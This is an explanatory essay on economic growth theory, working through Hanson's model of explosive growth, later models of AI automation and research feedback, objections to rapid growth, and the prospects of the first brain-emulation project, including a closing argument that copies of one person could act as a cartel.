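Hanson listed three requirements for explosive growth. Investments must on balance benefit people who did not make them, savings must be "carefully balanced" near i/a, and the marginal project must have a very high return. The requirement about savings sounds like a coincidence that somebody would have to arrange. But solving the formula for s shows that it takes care of itself:

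s = i/a − (p − a·n) / (a·A)

With the 1995 values, the savings rate is 50% minus 1.6%/A, so people save 34% if A is 10% and 49% if A is 160%. Higher returns make saving more worthwhile. The savings rate approaches i/a as returns rise, but it can't exceed i/a in steady growth, because consumption would then have to grow faster than investors' returns justify.

Later models support this reading. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, considered machines that build more machines and get better at it every year. They found that saving could not fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating, unless extra consumption lost its appeal faster and faster as people got richer. For that to happen, Hanson's *a* would have to rise without limit. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) derives an explosion in finite time when capital alone produces output, requiring only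 that the savings rate stay above some positive floor. The hard requirement is therefore the return on the marginal project.

### Why investments must benefit other people

The internality affects how high that return has to be. The table shows what 13% growth per person would require at different values of i. Investors want a 16% return in every row.

| Internality i | Total return A needed | Savings s needed |
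|---|---|---|
| 25% | 64% | 22.5% |
| 50% | 32% | 45% |
| 80% | 20% | 72% |
| 100% | 16% | 90% |
| 120% | 13.3% | 108% |

When investors keep only a small fraction of a project's gains, the project has to be extremely productive to get funded. Keeping a larger fraction makes fast growth easier, up to a point. In the bottom row, projects harm outsiders on balance. The investor's return looks good, but the economy gains so little from each project that to grow fast it would have to save more than everything it has.

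With i = 1.2, the formulas give the fastest possible growth when s is 100%:

g = (3% − 1.2 × 1.4%) / (1.2 − 1) = 6.6%

Suppose projects returned 10% in total. Investors would earn 12% and plan for their consumption to grow by 9% a year. But even if the world invested everything, consumption per person could grow by only 8.6%, because part of each investor's return would come at someone else's expense. Even that rate is out of reach, since nobody would be consuming anything. The equations therefore have no steady growth path on which all investors could carry out their plans.

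This result depends on a = 1. The general condition is i < a, so if the value of extra consumption fell faster as people consumed more, at a = 2, explosive growth would be possible even with i = 1.2. But at an internality of 50%, growth of 13% would then require projects to return 58% instead of 32%.

### How a race uses up the excess return

In 1995 many projects surely returned far more than the marginal one. Hanson thought a technology that improved those projects but not the marginal one would often not raise growth, because investors compete to start good projects first.

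In a hypothetical market, a drone delivery network costs $1 billion to set up, and only the first firm to build one gets any business. If the network opens in 2030, its future profits will be worth exactly $1 billion, so the firm will earn only the market return. Technology improves and the market grows, so the value of opening rises by 20% a year and reaches $2.49 billion in 2035. A firm with the sole right to build the network could wait until then and make $1.49 billion, which is worth $1.17 billion in 2030 at a 5% discount rate.

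Without that right, the firm risks a rival opening in 2034. Another firm could beat that rival by opening in 2033, and so on back to 2030. Customers get drone deliveries five years sooner, but the investors lose their extra profit.

Hanson's own example was Microsoft, whose control of the operating system for personal computers in the 1990s gave it many attractive investments that other firms could not make. But firms had earlier competed openly to supply that operating system, and they tried harder because they could see what the winner would get. They decided how much to spend mostly by whether they could expect a competitive return.

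A technology that investors expect to make a moderate number of projects far more profitable may not change economic growth or the market return. Suppose investors fund 1,000 projects of equal size, and the least profitable returns 10% in total. If they learn that 50 of the best will soon return 100%, they start those 50 earlier, until the average return is back near 10%. The economy grows faster only if the technology also creates many new projects that return more than the least profitable one funded before, so that people save more.

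Contestants can also race by spending more rather than starting early, and then the losers bear much of the cost. If ten firms each spend $900 million competing for a $9 billion prize, they break even as a group, while the winner is $8.1 billion ahead. We therefore can't infer much from an industry's low average return about how rich its leader can get.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) describes a modern version of the contest, in which people compete for control of future AI labour by saving. Each person's extra saving cancels out the others', so interest rates rise long before the technology arrives and nobody ends up with a larger share. Unlike the drone firms' rush, this competition leaves the economy with more capital.

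### When nobody expects the jump

Investors can't race to capture a profit they don't know about. Suppose that in 2028 one laboratory makes an unexpected discovery, and the $1 billion drone network becomes worth $10 billion to whoever opens it first. The laboratory's owner builds it and keeps the $9 billion profit. Rivals can copy the discovery later, but they can't go back and start building before it was made.

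Investors would partly anticipate most jumps, and the more surprising a jump is, the more of its value they keep. If investors had given the discovery a 10% chance, ten firms might have spent up to $90 million each preparing for it, or $900 million in total. When it happens, one firm gets $9 billion, and the ten firms as a group are $8.1 billion ahead. If they had been certain of it, they could have spent the whole $9 billion, leaving no gain.

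An unexpected jump still might not raise world growth. Hanson noted that letting projects earn more than the market return has the same effect in his equations as lowering the internality. If surprises raise the average total return across all projects from 10% to 12.5%, while the marginal project still pays its investor 5%, the internality becomes 5/12.5, or 40%. Since r is unchanged, consumption per person still grows by 2%, and savings fall from 34% to 27%. That leaves about a tenth more capital for producing things to consume, so people become richer once, and their consumption then grows at the same rate as before.

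Until rivals catch up, the owner of the discovery could earn far more than 5% by reinvesting its profits in its own project. Hanson's model can't show this, because it has one market return for everybody and leaves out the time rivals take to copy. It can explain why the world economy as a whole does or doesn't speed up, but it gives no reason to rule out one project growing quickly while the world economy grows slowly.

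Interest rates offer a rough check on whether investors expect a large jump from AI. If r = p + a·g, people who expect consumption to grow by 13% a year will lend only at a return of 16%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to inflation-adjusted interest rates over 30 to 50 years, which were low when they wrote, in 2023 or earlier. They argued that fear of an AI disaster would also raise rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly underestimating it. If markets are underestimating it, a jump would surprise most investors, and the technology's first owner would have more to gain.

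Low interest rates are weaker evidence against expected rapid growth if people differ in what they own. In Caleb Maresca's model with unequal households, growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the return on safe assets falls to near zero and the extra return on shares rises from 6% to over 20%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). This result is less of a problem for Hanson, whose r is the return on ordinary risky investments, than for anyone trying to infer expectations of AI from government bonds.

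### Patience, kinds of capital and copying

Hanson held human preferences fixed and justified this with an evolutionary argument. A child shares half of a parent's genes, so a parent should value resources for a child a generation from now about half as much as resources today. Halving over a 23-year generation gives a discount rate of 3% a year.

Even if that is right on average, more patient investors come to own a growing share of wealth. At a market return of 5%, someone with a discount rate of zero lets their consumption grow by 5% a year instead of 2%, and over a century becomes about eighteen times richer relative to everyone else. The typical dollar then belongs to a more patient owner, even though no individual has become more patient. This shift makes only a modest difference when growth is very fast. With p at 1% instead of 3%, growth of 13% would require a total return of 28%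 instead of 32%.

Treating all capital as one thing is a bigger simplification. In Hanson's model, a larger economy is as easy to expand as a small one, provided good projects multiply as fast as the economy does. Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* points out that this kind of assumption is fragile. If output is capital raised to a power α, the growth rate stays constant only when α is exactly 1. If α is slightly lower, growth eventually dies out, and if it is slightly higher, growth goes to infinity.

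But returns can diminish very slowly. With α = 0.9, the output from each unit of capital halves only after the capital stock has grown about a thousandfold. The economy would be transformed long before diminishing returns slowed its growth much. So the objection is strong against forecasts of infinite output but weaker against forecasts of very large growth.

A model with only one kind of capital also doesn't show who saves. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026), workers, owners of machines and owners of "artificial labour" save different fractions of their income. Suppose annual output is $100 trillion. Workers get $60 trillion, and the two groups of owners get $40 trillion and save 40% of it, or $16 trillion. If further automation costs $18 trillion a year, workers have to save the remaining $2 trillion.

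Now suppose automation reduces output to $95 trillion and wages to $30 trillion. The owners save $26 trillion and can pay for the next round of automation by themselves, unless its cost has risen too much. Automation can therefore become better able to finance itself even while it lowers output, as Edhan and Hellman found. Hanson's model leaves out this route to faster accumulation because its savings rise only when returns do.

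Hanson also assumed that the internality, i, does not depend on how much people save, though he acknowledged a link that he thought was probably weak. Faster growth could strengthen this link, since i would fall if innovators lost their profits sooner. If i fell from 50% to 25%, projects would need twice the return to produce the same growth. A lower i would help people who didn't invest, but if it fell too far, there would be too little incentive to sustain the growth.

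### The date of 2150

Hanson suggested that the world might enter the fast mode around 2150 even without any single dramatic technology. He estimated savings as a share of their ceiling for four dates and extended the trend to 100%. The next table repeats the calculation with a = 2. The internality cancels out, so the result does not depend on his assumption that it is one half.

| Year | Growth per person | Population growth | Share of ceiling, a = 1 | Share of ceiling, a = 2 |
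|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 13% | 27% |
| 1825 | 0.8% | 0.5% | 34% | 57% |
| 1905 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 50% | 79% |
| 1995 | 2.0% | 1.4% | 68% | 97% |

With Hanson's a = 1, the share rose by about 18 points between 1905 and 1995, so at that rate the remaining 32 points would take until about 2155. With a = 2, the same method would have put the singularity before 2010.

The date is also less well supported than it looks, because Hanson calculated savings from growth rates, using his own equations, rather than measuring them. In those equations the share reaches 100% only if growth becomes infinite (or if population growth rises to 3%), so extending the line to 100% assumes the explosive growth it seems to predict. The early growth rates are unreliable too, because the figures for 1750 cover only two countries, compared with more than a hundred for 1995.

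More recent figures do not continue the trend. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) reports that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by 3.7% a year, and that population was growing by about 1% a year by 2019. These rates put savings at roughly 65% of their ceiling, slightly below the 1995 figure. If world growth settled at 2.5% with population growing by 0.7%, the share would fall to 52%, about the same as in 1905.

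Hanson himself got much earlier dates from a different method. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message he posted on 5 June 1998, he wrote that the economy might switch to a faster mode of growth within about 50 years. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) divides history into hunting, farming and industrial modes, each of which grew over a hundred times faster than the one before. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, it would end around 2067 or 2075. The next mode would double the economy about every two weeks.

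This pattern rests on very few transitions. Hanson also checked his preferred model using only data up to 1900, and it predicted that world output would grow 22-fold over the following century. Output actually grew 37-fold. The prediction was too low mainly because the model dated the arrival of industry about forty years too late. In the final version of his paper, from December 2000, Hanson claimed only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new growth mode within a century.

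Roodman replaced the separate modes with one curve on which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, plus random shocks. When fitted to data since 10,000 BCE, the model's median year for infinite output is 2047. He did not take the infinity literally, and he contrasted it with the usual forecast that world growth will converge to 2.5% a year or less. He also recalled a 1960 paper that fitted a similar curve to population and projected an infinite population on 13 November 2026, though population growth has slowed since then.

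*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) gives a plausible explanation for why such curves go wrong. For most of history, more output meant more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This feedback loop broke from about 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose. Income per person in the leading economies has since grown at about 2% a year without speeding up. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise found that growth over the last half-century fell far behind the long-run trend. Davidson thought that AI able to do people's work could restore the loop, and judged growth of more than 30% a year by 2100 plausible but far from certain.

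Other evidence suggests that growth may slow down. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) found that productivity across many countries and periods is better described as rising by a constant amount than by a constant percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2% in the first year but by only 1% a year once it reaches 200, fifty years later. An economy on that path would move away from Hanson's fast mode unless some new technology changed the pattern.

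## What AI and emulations do to growth when every sector can use them

In Hanson's model, explosive growth requires a technology that raises the return on almost every kind of investment. Machines that could do any job, whether AI programs or brain emulations, might do this because every industry employs people. Hanson took up this case a few months later in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), which he revised as *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Everyone can buy the machines at the same price, so no firm has better machines than its rivals, and the gain is diffuse from the start.

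### When investors can build workers

Output in the model is

Y = A × L^0.25 × K^0.5 × M^0.02

where L is the number of workers, M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital (including people's education) and A is the general level of technology. The exponents show how much each input adds, so 1% more workers raise output by 0.25%. They sum to 0.77, which means that doubling all the inputs raises output by only 71%. Hanson assumed diminishing returns to keep growth steady, and thought this probably made his estimates too low.

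At first, a machine that could replace a worker would cost far more than the worker's wage, so nobody builds one. Ordinary computers do the few jobs they are best at and make everyone else more productive, so wages rise with output per person. But computer prices halve every two years. Once a machine worker becomes cheaper than a person, investors keep building them until wages fall to what a machine costs. After that, wages halve every two years too, so a job that paid $60,000 a year at the changeover would pay $1,875 ten years later.

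With Hanson's numbers, the growth rate is

g = (1% + h × 1.5% + c × 34.7%) / (0.5 − c)

Here 1% is the growth of general technology, 1.5% is population growth and 34.7% is the yearly rate at which computers get cheaper. The exponent h is for work that only people do, and c is for work that computers do. When machines can do every job, labour's 0.25 moves from h to c. The first three rows below are Hanson's, and the last two use his formula with other computer prices.

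| Case | h | c | Growth a year | Output doubles in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before machine workers | 0.25 | 0.02 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machines can do every job | 0 | 0.27 | 45% | 18 months |
| A fifth of labour's contribution stays human | 0.05 | 0.22 | 31% | 27 months |
| Every job, but computer prices halve every four years | 0 | 0.27 | 25% | 34 months |
| Every job, but computer prices stop falling | 0 | 0.27 | 4.3% | 16 years |

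In this model, growth speeds up because a quarter of production moves onto computers, whose price halves every two years. The bottom row shows that if computers stopped getting cheaper, growth would end up back at its original rate, even with machine workers.

The machine workforce doubles about every ten months, faster than output grows, so output per worker, counting machines, falls. Output per human rises by more than 40% a year. People who own capital become rich very quickly, while people who depend on wages may not earn enough to live on. A gain can therefore be spread across firms and industries without benefiting most people.

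Hanson checked whether a gradual takeover would change the result. If people's advantage over computers is three times as large in a job three quarters of the way up the scale as in one a quarter of the way up, and output per person grows by 22% a year, machines could go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years. In a version where technology improves with experience, handing less than 4% of labour's contribution to machines cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and handing over slightly more left no steady growth rate. The learning rates that match past growth are close to that point, so small errors in them would completely change the result.

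A different calculation does without falling computer prices. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, assumed that doubling workers and capital doubles output, and that technology stands still. In their model, output grows by more than 30% a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that people save. They priced an AI worker from two estimates, the cost of computing and the amount of computing a human brain does. Their best guess came to $15,000, which requires a savings rate of 20%, about what Western countries have managed in the past. But if the brain does ten times as much computing as they guessed, the cost is $150,000 and people would have to save everything. They also left out robot bodies, and the effect of so much demand on the price of chips. On the other side, hardware prices were halving about every two and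 a half years, so even the tenfold error would disappear in about eight.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the world's computers could have run at most 100 million such workers in 2023. In October 2026, Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, reported that the computing capacity then under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. An agent isn't necessarily as useful as a worker, but the supply of computers no longer looks like the main obstacle.

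### The work that machines can't speed up

When a fifth of labour's contribution stays human for ever, growth in Hanson's model only slows from 45% to 31%. His equation lets abundant machine work make up for scarce human work without limit. A stricter formula is

Y = 1 / (w/A + (1 − w)/B)

where A is productivity in the tasks machines can do, B is productivity in all other tasks, and w is the share of working time that the machine tasks take at the start. With A and B both at 1, Y is 1. Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work and machines can do half of it. If A rises without limit, those 50 hours shrink to nothing but the other 50 remain, so output doubles and then stops rising. If machines can do only 5 of the 100 hours, output rises by about 5%.

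| Share of work machines can do | Output if A rises tenfold | Output if A rises without limit | The same, if freed workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 | 10,000 |

The last column comes from a model by Erdil and Besiroglu in which workers and equipment can move between tasks. When machines take over 90% of the work, ten times as many people can do the remaining tenth, and output rises 100-fold instead of tenfold. This requires machine work to be practically free. If AI only supplied ten times as much labour to each task as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold, even if every task were automated.

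Suppose human-only tasks take 5% of working time. Under the stricter formula, these tasks cap output at 20 times its old level, or 400 times if workers can move into them. An economy growing at Hanson's 45% a year would reach the first limit in about 7 years and the second in about 13. The choice of formula therefore affects how long fast growth lasts more than whether it starts.

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is 1 in Hanson's equation and 0.5 in the stricter formula. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates from 0.45 to 0.87 for labour and capital in the United States. These come from an economy in which machines have replaced people in only some tasks, so they may be of little use for predicting one where machines can do nearly everything.

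Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built bottlenecks into a growth model in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, drawing on William Baumol's observation that industries with slow productivity growth take up a growing share of people's spending. In the formula above, a tenfold improvement in half of the work reduces that half's share of working time from 50% to 9%. Further improvement there hardly matters, because people already spend nearly all their time on the other half. The Foundation for American Innovation gives the example of televisions, which have become cheap while childcare and health care have become expensive.

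Aghion, Jones and Jones found conditions under which growth stays steady even as automation approaches 100%. This can happen in the model with mobile workers, where output is 1/f² and f is the fraction of tasks that machines can't yet do. If machines take over 1% of the *remaining* tasks each year, f shrinks by 1% and output grows by about 2%. After 460 years, only 1% of tasks would be left to people, and output would still be growing by about 2% a year.

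If machines instead take over 1% of the *original* tasks each year, all the tasks are automated in a century. Growth starts at 2%, reaches 4% when half the tasks are left and is about 20% when a tenth are left, because each newly automated task then frees a larger share of the workers production still relies on. Later growth therefore depends heavily on whether the last tasks are much harder to automate than the early ones. Both paths look the same for the first few years, so present growth rates are almost no help in judging this.

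### Sectors that help each other's research

In the models so far, machines make goods, and technology improves at a given rate or through experience. If AI also does research, progress in one industry can speed up research in another. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, modelled the economy as a network of sectors linked in this way. Each sector has its own technology, and new ideas get harder to find as that technology advances. Two kinds of feedback counteract this. Better technology in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback is stronger than the drag from ideas getting harder to find.

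Two sectors and some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that, in the long run, 1% more research effort makes AI software 0.8% better and chips 2% better. AI does all software research and a fraction *a* of chip research, while people do the rest of the chip research and their number grows by 2% a year. Better software and better chips each let the same budget run more AI researchers, so the AI research workforce grows at a rate x, the sum of the two improvement rates:

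software growth = 0.8x

chip growth = 2 × (a × x + (1 − a) × 2%)

x = 4% × (1 − a) / (0.2 − 2a)

| AI's share of chip research | Chip growth a year | Software growth a year | Growth of AI research workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 16% | 20% |
| 5% | 8% | 30% | 38% |
| 9% | 36% | 146% | 182% |
| 10% | no steady rate | no steady rate | no steady rate |

The explosion comes when 0.8 + 2a reaches 1. At that point the software loop has a strength of 0.8 and the chip loop only 0.2, so neither could cause the explosion alone. A small amount of automation in chip research is enough because the software loop is already close to the threshold.

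Paying for research out of growing output lowers the threshold further. If output rises by 0.1% for every 1% of x, and firms increase their spending on computers in proportion, the AI workforce grows at 1.1x. The condition becomes 1.1 × (0.8 + 2a) ≥ 1, so AI needs to do only about 5.5% of chip research instead of 10%.

In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. This is better read as some years of very fast growth than as infinite output. The 5% is surprisingly small, and it depends on how AI and human research combine. In the two-sector example, AI research can make up for a shortage of human research without limit, as in Hanson's equation. Under the stricter formula, doing 5% of chip research infinitely fast would speed up chip research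 as a whole by only about 5%, or 11% if people could move to the remaining work. Davidson and colleagues found that their result still holds with bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough, but a fixed 5% would probably not be enough.

The strength of each loop is also uncertain. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives subjective estimates of the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, where AI helps to build more chips.

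Researchers usually infer the strength of the software loop from whether software has historically improved faster than research effort grew. Even if it has, Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that a software-only explosion might come later than the usual model suggests, because research can't speed up in proportion to the number of researchers working at once. Suppose ten times as many researchers make research only about three times as fast. If ideas also get harder to find half as quickly as in the usual model, each 1% of extra effort still improves software as much in the long run, but the explosion takes twice as long to arrive.

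### If one firm keeps the spillovers

The network contains sectors rather than firms, so it doesn't represent who owns what. But the two-sector example can show what happens if an AI company doesn't let anyone else use its software.

Suppose the software could do 12% of chip research. If chip designers can use it, the loops add up to 0.8 + 0.24 = 1.04, and growth explodes. The AI company gets better chips, but everyone else, including its rivals, can buy them too. If the company refuses to share, it keeps its lead in software, but people go on doing all chip research. The sum then stays at 0.8, and the company's AI workforce grows by 20% a year instead of exploding.

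The company could avoid this by doing its own chip research and keeping the designs. The whole loop would then run inside one firm, which could grow explosively while rivals that had only their own software stayed at 0.8. But the company would have to pay for everything out of its own revenue rather than the world's growing output. With the financing link from the earlier example, sharing would let the loops reach 1.1 × 1.04 = 1.14, while a company whose income did not grow would have only 1.04. If the software loop had a strength above 1 on its own, the company would not need chip designers at all, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind in 2008.

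In a network, a localised growth explosion therefore requires one owner to control enough links to complete the feedback loop. The more sectors the loop must pass through, the more firms share the gain.

### Broad automation or automated research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that most of the value would come from AI doing ordinary work across the economy. The leaders of AI companies often expect the largest benefits to come through scientific research instead. Erdil has since co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so he has a financial interest in the claim.

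Erdil and Barnett started from American growth accounts. Output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Official estimates attribute 0.2 percentage points of this to private research, and Erdil and Barnett added another 0.2 for public research, so research accounts for about 20% of the growth. More capital per worker explains around half. The rest comes from sources such as better management, practice and the spread of existing techniques. American firms spend about $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on research, roughly in line with these contributions. Labour is a much larger input. By their estimate, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, about five times as much as 1% more research.

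Jones and Summers, by contrast, credited research with all growth in income per person. Part of the difference comes from how capital is counted. When research makes an economy more productive, firms find it worthwhile to install more machines, and growth accounts list those machines separately. Suppose a 1% rise in capital raises output by 0.4%, which fits Erdil and Barnett's 0.6% for labour. Counting the extra machines then raises research's contribution from 0.4 to about 0.67 points, or from 20% to 35% of growth.

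Companies that do research capture only a small share of its value, because they can't charge everyone who later benefits from an idea. This is another reason to expect AI companies to concentrate on ordinary work, such as handling invoices, where they can charge the customer who benefits.

Erdil and Barnett also expected research jobs to be hard to automate. They judged that only 6 of 14 tasks that medical scientists do needed only abstract reasoning. The others involved work such as preparing tissue samples or running a microscope. They argued that by the time AI could do all these tasks, it could already do most other jobs.

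A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, accepted much of this but expected AI research to be an exception. AI researchers earn very high salaries, regulators leave their work mostly alone, and AI companies know the job better than any other. Mistakes also matter less in research than in surgery, where one bad step can ruin an operation. A scientist can have a hundred bad ideas and still succeed with one good one. A brilliant but unreliable AI could therefore be useful in a laboratory years before anyone trusted it in a hospital.

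Erdil and Barnett doubted that automating AI research would set off an explosion, even if it came early, because new algorithms have to be tested on computers. One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. If the same figure held for thinking and computing in AI research, and the two mattered equally, unlimited thinking on a fixed stock of computers would speed up research at most about fivefold. Nobody has a good estimate of the figure for AI research. The reply also points out that the article leaves out chip technology, where AI could help relieve the shortage of computing.

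Some of the disagreement is about what "value" means. Readers of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* on the forum LessWrong objected that curing diseases would be worth more to them than any amount of ordinary work. A co-author replied with a narrower claim, that automating research alone would raise output by much less than automating the rest of labour. New technologies still matter on this view, but they depend on factories, tools and ordinary labour as much as on researchers.

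The growth models give that narrower claim some support. In the revised version of their review, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not. In the network model, which Korinek developed with three other economists, automating software research leads to a singularity in six years. The two results are compatible because the simulation also includes 5% automation everywhere else, so the software sector isn't isolated.

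The order in which AI automates jobs affects who gains. If it spreads through ordinary work first, its developers earn money by selling to millions of businesses, and everybody can see the change. Erdil and Barnett call such a takeoff "diffuse and salient". If it automates AI research first, much of the progress could happen inside a few companies before the rest of the economy changes much. The reply adds that governments may prefer to automate chip design or weapons research, even when other uses would raise output more, because those fields add more to national power.

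### Objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine arguments against economic growth reaching 30% a year or more. They judged widespread automation followed by such growth about as likely as not this century, but warned against confidence in that estimate.

Limits on land and energy would stop explosive growth only after it had transformed the economy. People have built on about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and the sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use. On these figures, output could grow at least 50-fold before land ran short, even if nobody learned to use it more efficiently. That allows about 15 years of growth at 30% a year.

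Slow automation looks like one of the better objections to explosive growth, because it requires only that some tasks be much harder to automate than others. If automation raised output 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average only 12% a year. Over 35 years, it would average 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu thought 30 to 40 years was about the slowest the transition could plausibly be, and considered robotics the most likely cause of delay.

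If companies can't get AI systems to do what they intend, they may keep people in charge of important decisions. If people keep a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity of substitution is a third, which is lower than the usual estimates, output could rise eightfold. Over ten years, that would be growth of 23% a year.

*Regulation.* Governments could restrict large training runs or require human supervision in courts and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu thought this unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because every country would have a strong incentive to leave restriction to others. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the export of some machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took out machines, blueprints and workers anyway, and Parliament eventually lifted the bans. The comparison is imperfect, since AI depends on data centres, but it shows how hard it may be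 for a country to keep a large productivity gain at home.

Customers may prefer people for some jobs. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that machines already do most of the work of making coffee, yet a barista in Washington earns several times the average Indian wage because Americans are rich enough to pay for human service. In Hanson's model, work that only people can do slows growth and keeps wages rising with output.

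The Foundation for American Innovation raised two further objections after the review appeared. One is that returns to scale in a single business need not carry over to the economy. A pizzeria may get more efficient as it grows, but customers eventually want hamburgers, and ideas about pizza don't help much with making them. In the network model, this objection assumes weak links between sectors. That is probably right for pizza, but less convincing for software that can do research, because such software is useful in many fields.

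Limits on how much people can consume might also stop growth eventually, since even someone with a hundred cars has only 24 hours a day to use them. But most people are far from that point, and these limits seem unlikely to constrain growth while billions are still poor. Erdil and Besiroglu note that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would increase output by orders of magnitude in most places, without any new technology.

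Critics have also questioned the growth theory behind these forecasts. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that research gets harder as technology advances, and take the size of this effect from studies of falling research productivity. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* points out that the same data fit another explanation. Each product may get harder to improve, while entrepreneurs keep replacing old products with new ones that are easy to improve and the number of products rises with the population. The effect of a billion AI researchers would then depend partly on whether they worked together on existing products or each worked on a new one.

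## How the first brain-emulation project would fare

In the growth models, every industry can buy machine workers at the same price. But the first project to build them would be the only one to have them for a while. Hanson described how this might go in "Emulations Go Foom", a November 2008 blog post that appears with its replies in Hanson and Yudkowsky. He assumed that brain emulations arrive before any other machine that can do most human work.

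*Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson, 2012) lists three things a brain-emulation project needs: fast computers, a way to scan a brain in fine detail, and models of how each type of brain cell responds to the signals it receives. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from an Oxford workshop, suggests that a complete record of the cells and connections would be enough, together with the local rules by which they change from moment to moment. Nobody would need to understand how the whole brain produces thought, just as a programmer can reproduce an old games console in software without knowing how any of the games work.

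### Dozens of groups try

An emulation that costs more to run than any person earns has little direct value. If one cost less than most wages, Hanson thought exclusive rights to it would be worth many trillions of dollars. A project with a 1% chance of success might therefore be worth $1 trillion to society, but he doubted that anyone would trust it with that much money, because so many clever-sounding people make crazy claims.

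Suppose success would be worth $200 trillion to the world and investors would keep Nordhaus's 2.2%, or $4.4 trillion. A 1% chance of success is then worth $2 trillion to society but only $44 billion to the investors. Hanson expected dozens of groups to try once a 1% chance cost less than $1 billion. At that price, trying could be worthwhile for investors even if their odds or their share of the gains were much lower than assumed here.

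Most early brain-emulation projects would fail within a decade, because few investors put up with ten years of losses. Later projects would learn from these failures what not to try. Eventually one would produce an emulation that was clearly sane and willing to cooperate.

Hanson could not see how the first project could be much more than a year ahead of its nearest rival, because news of even a very expensive success would attract enormous investment. He also doubted that there were many different ways to emulate a brain, so rivals would not have to start over.

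His estimate depends heavily on rivals being able to learn from the winner. If 36 groups each have an independent 1% chance of success, there is a 30% chance that at least one succeeds. In about five out of six of those cases, only one group does. The others could then catch up within a year only if they found out what the winner had done differently, or if they had been on the right track and just lacked money.

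### From a working emulation to a product

The leader would next need to make its emulation cheaper. Hanson expected engineers to cut the cost by several factors of ten quite easily, by trying shortcuts and checking that the emulation stayed sane. After that, savings would get harder to find. If the first emulation cost $100 million a year to run and did the work of an engineer who costs $200,000, a hundredfold saving would bring its cost down to $1 million, still too much to compete with the engineer. A thousandfold saving would bring it down to $100,000, half the engineer's cost.

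Yudkowsky thought this was a much bigger claim than it looked, because anyone who could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without driving it insane could probably also make it smarter, and the scenario would no longer be about ordinary human minds. Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably copy far more detail than necessary. That reasonably explains the early savings, since a team in a hurry would rather include too much detail than too little. It is much less clear whether leaving out detail could save a factor of a thousand.

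Some project would start selling emulations once they cost much less than the wages of a profession whose members were willing to be scanned. Selling would increase the risk of leaks, but Hanson thought the revenue would be irresistible. Regulators might take months or years to approve the product, and customers would have to reorganise their work around it. Different projects might be the first to emulate a brain, to sell emulations and to reach very low costs. Much would depend on thousands of small improvements and on good relations with suppliers and regulators.

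This is why Hanson expected huge profits without a takeover. Suppose emulations can do work that now pays $10 trillion a year. In the year before rivals arrive, the leader supplies a fifth of that work at just under the human wage, and its costs are half its price. It makes a profit of $1 trillion, or about 1% of world output. Then competition pushes the price down. Hanson thought the leading country might come to dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. He expected nothing more extreme unless there was a strong world government or a powerful cartel. Everyone else would be buying and building emulations too, so the whole economy would grow faster.

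### Copies of one loyal person

Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, replied that the leading project could be its own cartel. Before it succeeds, the project employs thousands of people of varying ability, each with their own aims. Afterwards it can make a million copies of its best people, and copies of the same person start with the same aims. They could buy computers in several countries and negotiate with governments as a bloc. Ordinary cartels tend to break up because each member can gain by cheating the others, but copies of someone who cares mainly about the group's success would have much less reason to cheat.

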